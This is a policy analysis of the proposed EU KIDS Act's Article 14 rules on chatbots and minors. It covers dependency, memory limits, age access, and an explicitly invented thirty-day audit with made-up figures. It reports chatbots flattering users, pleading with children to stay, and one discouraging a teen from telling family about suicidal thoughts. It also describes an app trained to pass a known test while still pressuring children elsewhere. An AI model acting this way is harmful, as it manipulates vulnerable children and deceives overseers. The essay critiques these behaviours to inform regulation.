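Some evidence also suggests that the problem isn't limited to companions. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* argues that general assistants share the traits that produce dependency, including sycophancy and interactions designed to prolong use. In June 2026 YouGov surveyed 970 French children aged 11 to 17. Among those who used AI companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% of those who used general-purpose AI. Galissaire (2026), who reports the survey in *What Teenagers'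 AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, warns that these figures are not evidence of addiction. But the 14-point gap is too small to justify regulating companions while ignoring general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT.

### What companies would have to do

For both kinds of chatbot, a company would have to:

- avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency;
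- by default, not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it;
- assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards;
- give children under 13 access only through tools that a parent controls.

Extra rules would apply to a chatbot inside a social network, video-sharing platform or game. The company could not activate it automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and would have to make opting out easy. The Article 28 guidelines already recommend much of this, but Article 14 would make it binding. Snapchat's original launch of My AI would clearly have breached these rules, because it pinned the chatbot above users' friends.

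These extra rules might not apply to WhatsApp because the KIDS Act doesn't cover messaging services. Meta would still have to design Meta AI so that it didn't encourage dependency, but could perhaps keep displaying the chatbot prominently among a teenager's private chats.

Small firms would be exempt only from monitoring after release, so a companion app with 30 staff would still have to follow the design rules. Their exemption under the DSA is much broader, covering Articles 25 and 28. The narrower exemption is still awkward because dependency may take weeks to develop, and monitoring is the duty most likely to detect it. But monitoring can be expensive, and reading children's private chats raises other problems. A reasonable compromise would be for small firms to report a few automated statistics, such as how often minors use the app after midnight.

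Under Article 34(2) of the proposal, the AI Act's supervisors would enforce these duties. Galissaire explains that, depending on the case, the supervisor could be a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. The AI Office would be a natural choice for ChatGPT, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model behind it.

### Children under 13

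The KIDS Act would generally bar children under 13 from having their own social media accounts, but it would let them use AI companions with a parent's permission. The child safety report that the Commission received in July 2026 had similarly advised against unsupervised access to companions for this age group, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn't be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026).

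Galissaire asks what evidence justifies giving companions the milder treatment. In the French survey, 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they regularly used AI companions, although most of these services exclude children under 13. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

Parents may also be poorly placed to supervise. In the same survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general-purpose AI at least weekly, but parents put the figure at 26%. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support in guiding their children's use. Requiring a parent to turn the chatbot on would help where parents don't know what their children use, because they can't approve an app they have never heard of, but it would not protect a 12-year-old who successfully claims to be 19.

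The European Parliament's consumer protection committee called for a minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without parental consent, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. A 14-year-old would then need a parent's permission, which Article 14 does not appear to require. An age limit is easier to apply than a test for dependency, but it would not make companions safer for 16-year-olds.

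### When does attachment become dependency?

Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said when presenting the proposal that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. But the text still allows a chatbot to be friendly, and even to simulate a relationship, as long as the way it does so is unlikely to create dependency.

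Roeingh shows why that line is hard to draw. A companion remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises to always be there. When the child feels misunderstood, it encourages them to come back and talk. Each message could be harmless, but months of them might lead the child to rely on the chatbot instead of other people.

Roeingh lists three warning signs: a chatbot acts hurt when a child says goodbye, claims that nothing could replace it, or draws the child away from friends and family. All three are visible in the chatbot's messages, so a company can look for them. The child's behaviour is harder to interpret. Suppose one 14-year-old talks to a companion for 40 minutes every evening and sees friends at weekends. Another talks to it for 20 minutes but has stopped confiding in anyone else, because the chatbot "understands me better". The second child is probably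 more dependent, but a limit on screen time would flag the first.

Distress at losing the chatbot is also an imperfect sign of dependence, since a child may cry over a lost diary without depending on it. I would give more weight to whether the child keeps using the chatbot despite wanting to stop, or gives up friendships and sleep for it.

#### Could a company know before release?

A company can test its chatbot's behaviour before release by sending it thousands of goodbyes and counting how often it pleads with the user to stay. Finding out how that behaviour affects children takes much longer. The British trial that varied a chatbot's warmth needed four weeks to show that its adult participants wanted the warm version more but liked it less. Repeating it with lonely 13-year-olds would raise ethical problems, because the researchers would be testing whether the product harms them.

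Age makes a design's effects even harder to predict, because a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old may respond to it differently. A company would therefore have to combine tests of the chatbot with research on adults and whatever is known about children.

The word "likely" makes this more manageable, because a company would not have to be certain. If its companion begs users not to leave in a third of conversations, the company could hardly argue that the risk was unforeseeable. The risk is much harder to judge when a companion is simply kind, patient and available at any hour. After an honest assessment before release, the company might conclude that nobody knows yet, and it would have to rely on monitoring.

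### Is a chatbot that forgets safer?

Article 14(1)(b) would generally stop a chatbot from using what a minor said in earlier conversations. The reasons in Recital 32 of the proposal, as Roeingh explains, are that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns over time.

The privacy argument is stronger. A child who talks to a companion every day for a year may tell it about family arguments, a crush and an illness, with little idea who might read this later. But a limit on using old conversations may not require companies to delete them, so deletion would still depend partly on the GDPR.

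The evidence that memory causes dependency is weaker. Teenagers describe distress when a companion loses its memory, but in the British trial memory had little effect on most outcomes. The concern about harmful patterns is plausible in particular cases. For example, a chatbot that remembers a 14-year-old's target weight could resume the same diet conversation every morning.

A chatbot that cannot access earlier conversations can also be dangerous. Suppose a 13-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday night that they have thought about suicide. On Tuesday the child writes, "I'm giving away my console. Which of my friends should get it?" After Monday's conversation, the question is a serious warning sign, but a chatbot with no record of that conversation may just help the child choose a friend.

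The safety exception exists for cases like this, but its effect depends heavily on how broadly courts would read it. Almost any detail about a child could matter for safety, so a company might keep everything and justify it as a precaution. If the exception covered only explicit mentions of suicide, the chatbot would lose the vaguer remarks that often come first, such as "I'm tired of everything".

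One solution would be to keep a short safety note separate from the rest of the conversation. It could record that a child mentioned suicide on Monday, without naming a crush or giving the details of a family argument. The note should expire after a set period, so that a child who was writing a sad story for school doesn't face weeks of worried questions. The chatbot could use the note to respond more carefully, but not to tell the child how much it had missed them.

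A chatbot's memory isn't enough to keep a child safe, though. ChatGPT at times discouraged Adam Raine from telling his family about suicidal thoughts he had already disclosed to it. The chatbot's response when a child discloses such thoughts matters most. If it helps the child contact a parent or a crisis line that night, much less depends on what it remembers the next day.

The rule's effect would also depend on who can turn memory on and what counts as one conversation. "By default" suggests that someone could turn memory on, and the protection would be fairly weak if a 13-year-old could do so with one tap. Some companion apps keep a single chat that never ends. If a message from March still counts as part of the current conversation in June, the app could remember nearly everything without breaking the rule.

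### An invented thirty-day audit

Suppose an auditor wants to test a companion app before release. The auditor uses a language model to simulate 200 children aged 13, each with a different personality and family. Every simulated child talks to the app once a day for thirty days. The auditor repeats this with three versions of the app that differ only in what they remember, and measures three things:

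1. how often the app pressures the child to stay after a goodbye in the last five days;
2. how often it encourages the child to talk to a friend or another person after a quarrel on day 20;
3. how often it checks whether the child is safe when the child mentions giving away a console on day 13, having mentioned suicide on day 12.

All the results in this table are invented:

| Measure | Forgets everything | Keeps only a safety note | Remembers everything |
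|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure after a goodbye, days 26 to 30 | 5% | 5% | 18% |
| Encourages contact with people, day 20 | 70% | 69% | 45% |
| Checks on the child's safety, day 13 | 6% | 74% | 76% |

In the first five days, all three versions pressured the child after about 4% of goodbyes, so a test of single conversations would have missed the later difference between them. By the end, a child using the version that remembers everything would face this pressure about five times a month, compared with once or twice for the others.

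These results would be good evidence that full memory makes this app clingier, at least with simulated children, because nothing else differed between the versions. They would also weaken any claim that the app needs full memory for safety, since the safety note worked almost as well. An authority could reasonably ask why the company wanted to release the full-memory version.

The audit would not show that any real child became dependent, because simulated children have no friends to neglect or sleep to lose. They may also write more clearly than a real 13-year-old, who might hint at suicide through a song lyric or a joke. The auditor could partly check this by comparing the simulated messages with anonymised ones from real teenagers who had agreed to share them.

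An app that treated every message as an emergency would score 100% on the third measure, so the auditor would also need to count false alarms among children who had never mentioned suicide.

Article 14 doesn't set a passing score. Even if an app pressured children to stay after only 5% of goodbyes, that would happen 5,000 times a day if 100,000 children each said goodbye once a day. A company could also train its app to pass a known test, and the app could still pressure children in situations the test doesn't cover. The auditor should therefore keep some of the test scenarios secret and change them regularly.

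It also matters who runs the test. In its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, supports the proposal but wants its protections clearly defined and independently verified. Goutbeek, in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, suggests independent assessments modelled on Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars and publishes safety ratings. Published ratings would let parents compare companions and give companies a reason to exceed the legal minimum. The ratings would need follow-up with real users, though, just as engineers can check crash-test dummies against injuries in real accidents.

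### New York and California

New York's S9051B and California's SB 1119, both signed in autumn 2026, specify the regulated features more precisely than Article 14 does. Both states already had laws from 2025 that require companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. New York's requirement covers all users, while California's covers minors.

An authority can check a three-hour reminder by timing it, and a developer knows exactly what to build. But like the AI Act's disclosure rule, the reminder does little for a child who already knows that the companion is software.

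Naming a more harmful feature would help, but companies can work around a list of banned features. If a law banned only pleas to stay, a companion could instead hint that it had one more thing to say, the tactic that kept people chatting longest in the experiment on goodbyes. Article 14's general wording could cover both tactics, but there would be more argument about whether it applied to each.

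The EU could combine the two approaches, as the Digital Fairness Act would for dark patterns. Article 14 could keep its general duty and add a short list of chatbot behaviours that are always illegal with minors, such as claiming to suffer when the child leaves or discouraging the child from confiding in other people. Both behaviours are easy to test for before release, and it is hard to think of a good reason for a children's chatbot to do either.

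### Would Article 14 go too far?

The lawyer Peter Caddock warns that the KIDS Act could impose new duties on companies whose services are not aimed at children (Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026)). This is a fair concern for chatbots. A museum might offer a chatbot that plays Napoleon, and a language school might offer one for practising small talk. Neither is likely to make a child dependent on it, but if they count as general conversational chatbots, both organisations would have to assess the risks and limit the chatbots' memory.

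The compliance burden should depend on the product. A two-page assessment may be enough for the Napoleon chatbot, while a companion that tells teenagers it loves them needs something like the audit described above. If the final law doesn't make this clear, small organisations may decide that offering a chatbot isn't worth the effort.

Another objection is that children would lose useful tools. The text targets dependency and does not require companies to remove all warmth, but a company worried about fines might do so anyway, leaving a sad teenager with only a telephone number and a disclaimer. The objection is stronger against the memory rule, which applies whether or not the memory is likely to cause harm. A maths tutor is less useful if it forgets every evening that a 12-year-old struggles with fractions. Parliament and the Council could allow a tutor to store a record of school progress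 that the child and a parent can see and delete.

Age checks would also affect adults. The duties apply unless age assurance has shown that the user is over 18, so a 70-year-old widower who wants his AI companion to remember his late wife's name would have to prove his age. He might reasonably dislike doing so in the app where he discusses his grief. The Commission's age verification app would largely address this concern, though it would be less useful for identifying children under 13.

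#### Does it matter that Article 14 leaves out training?

Roeingh, by contrast, argues that the proposal might miss the cause of the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Chatbots can become agreeable and human-like through training, which Article 14 does not expressly mention.

The duty covers how a system behaves as well as its design features, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. If training made a companion plead with children to stay, the company could not argue in its defence that nobody had written the pleas. The company could retrain the model, change its instructions or block such replies, and the authority would only need to check whether the pleas had stopped.

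This works less well for a small company that rents its model from a larger one. The small company can add instructions and filters but cannot retrain the model, and clinging may reappear whenever the supplier releases an update. The company that trained the model might have no duty under Article 14 unless it also offered a chatbot to minors.

Training records would also help an authority to judge risks that are hard to see in tests. Chai Research, for example, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would send another message. A company that did this for an app popular with 13-year-olds should have to explain how it prevented the app from learning to discourage users from leaving. The final law could require companies to state in their risk assessments whether they had trained for longer conversations or more frequent use. This would add only a few lines to the assessment, and the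 authority could use them to decide what to examine first.
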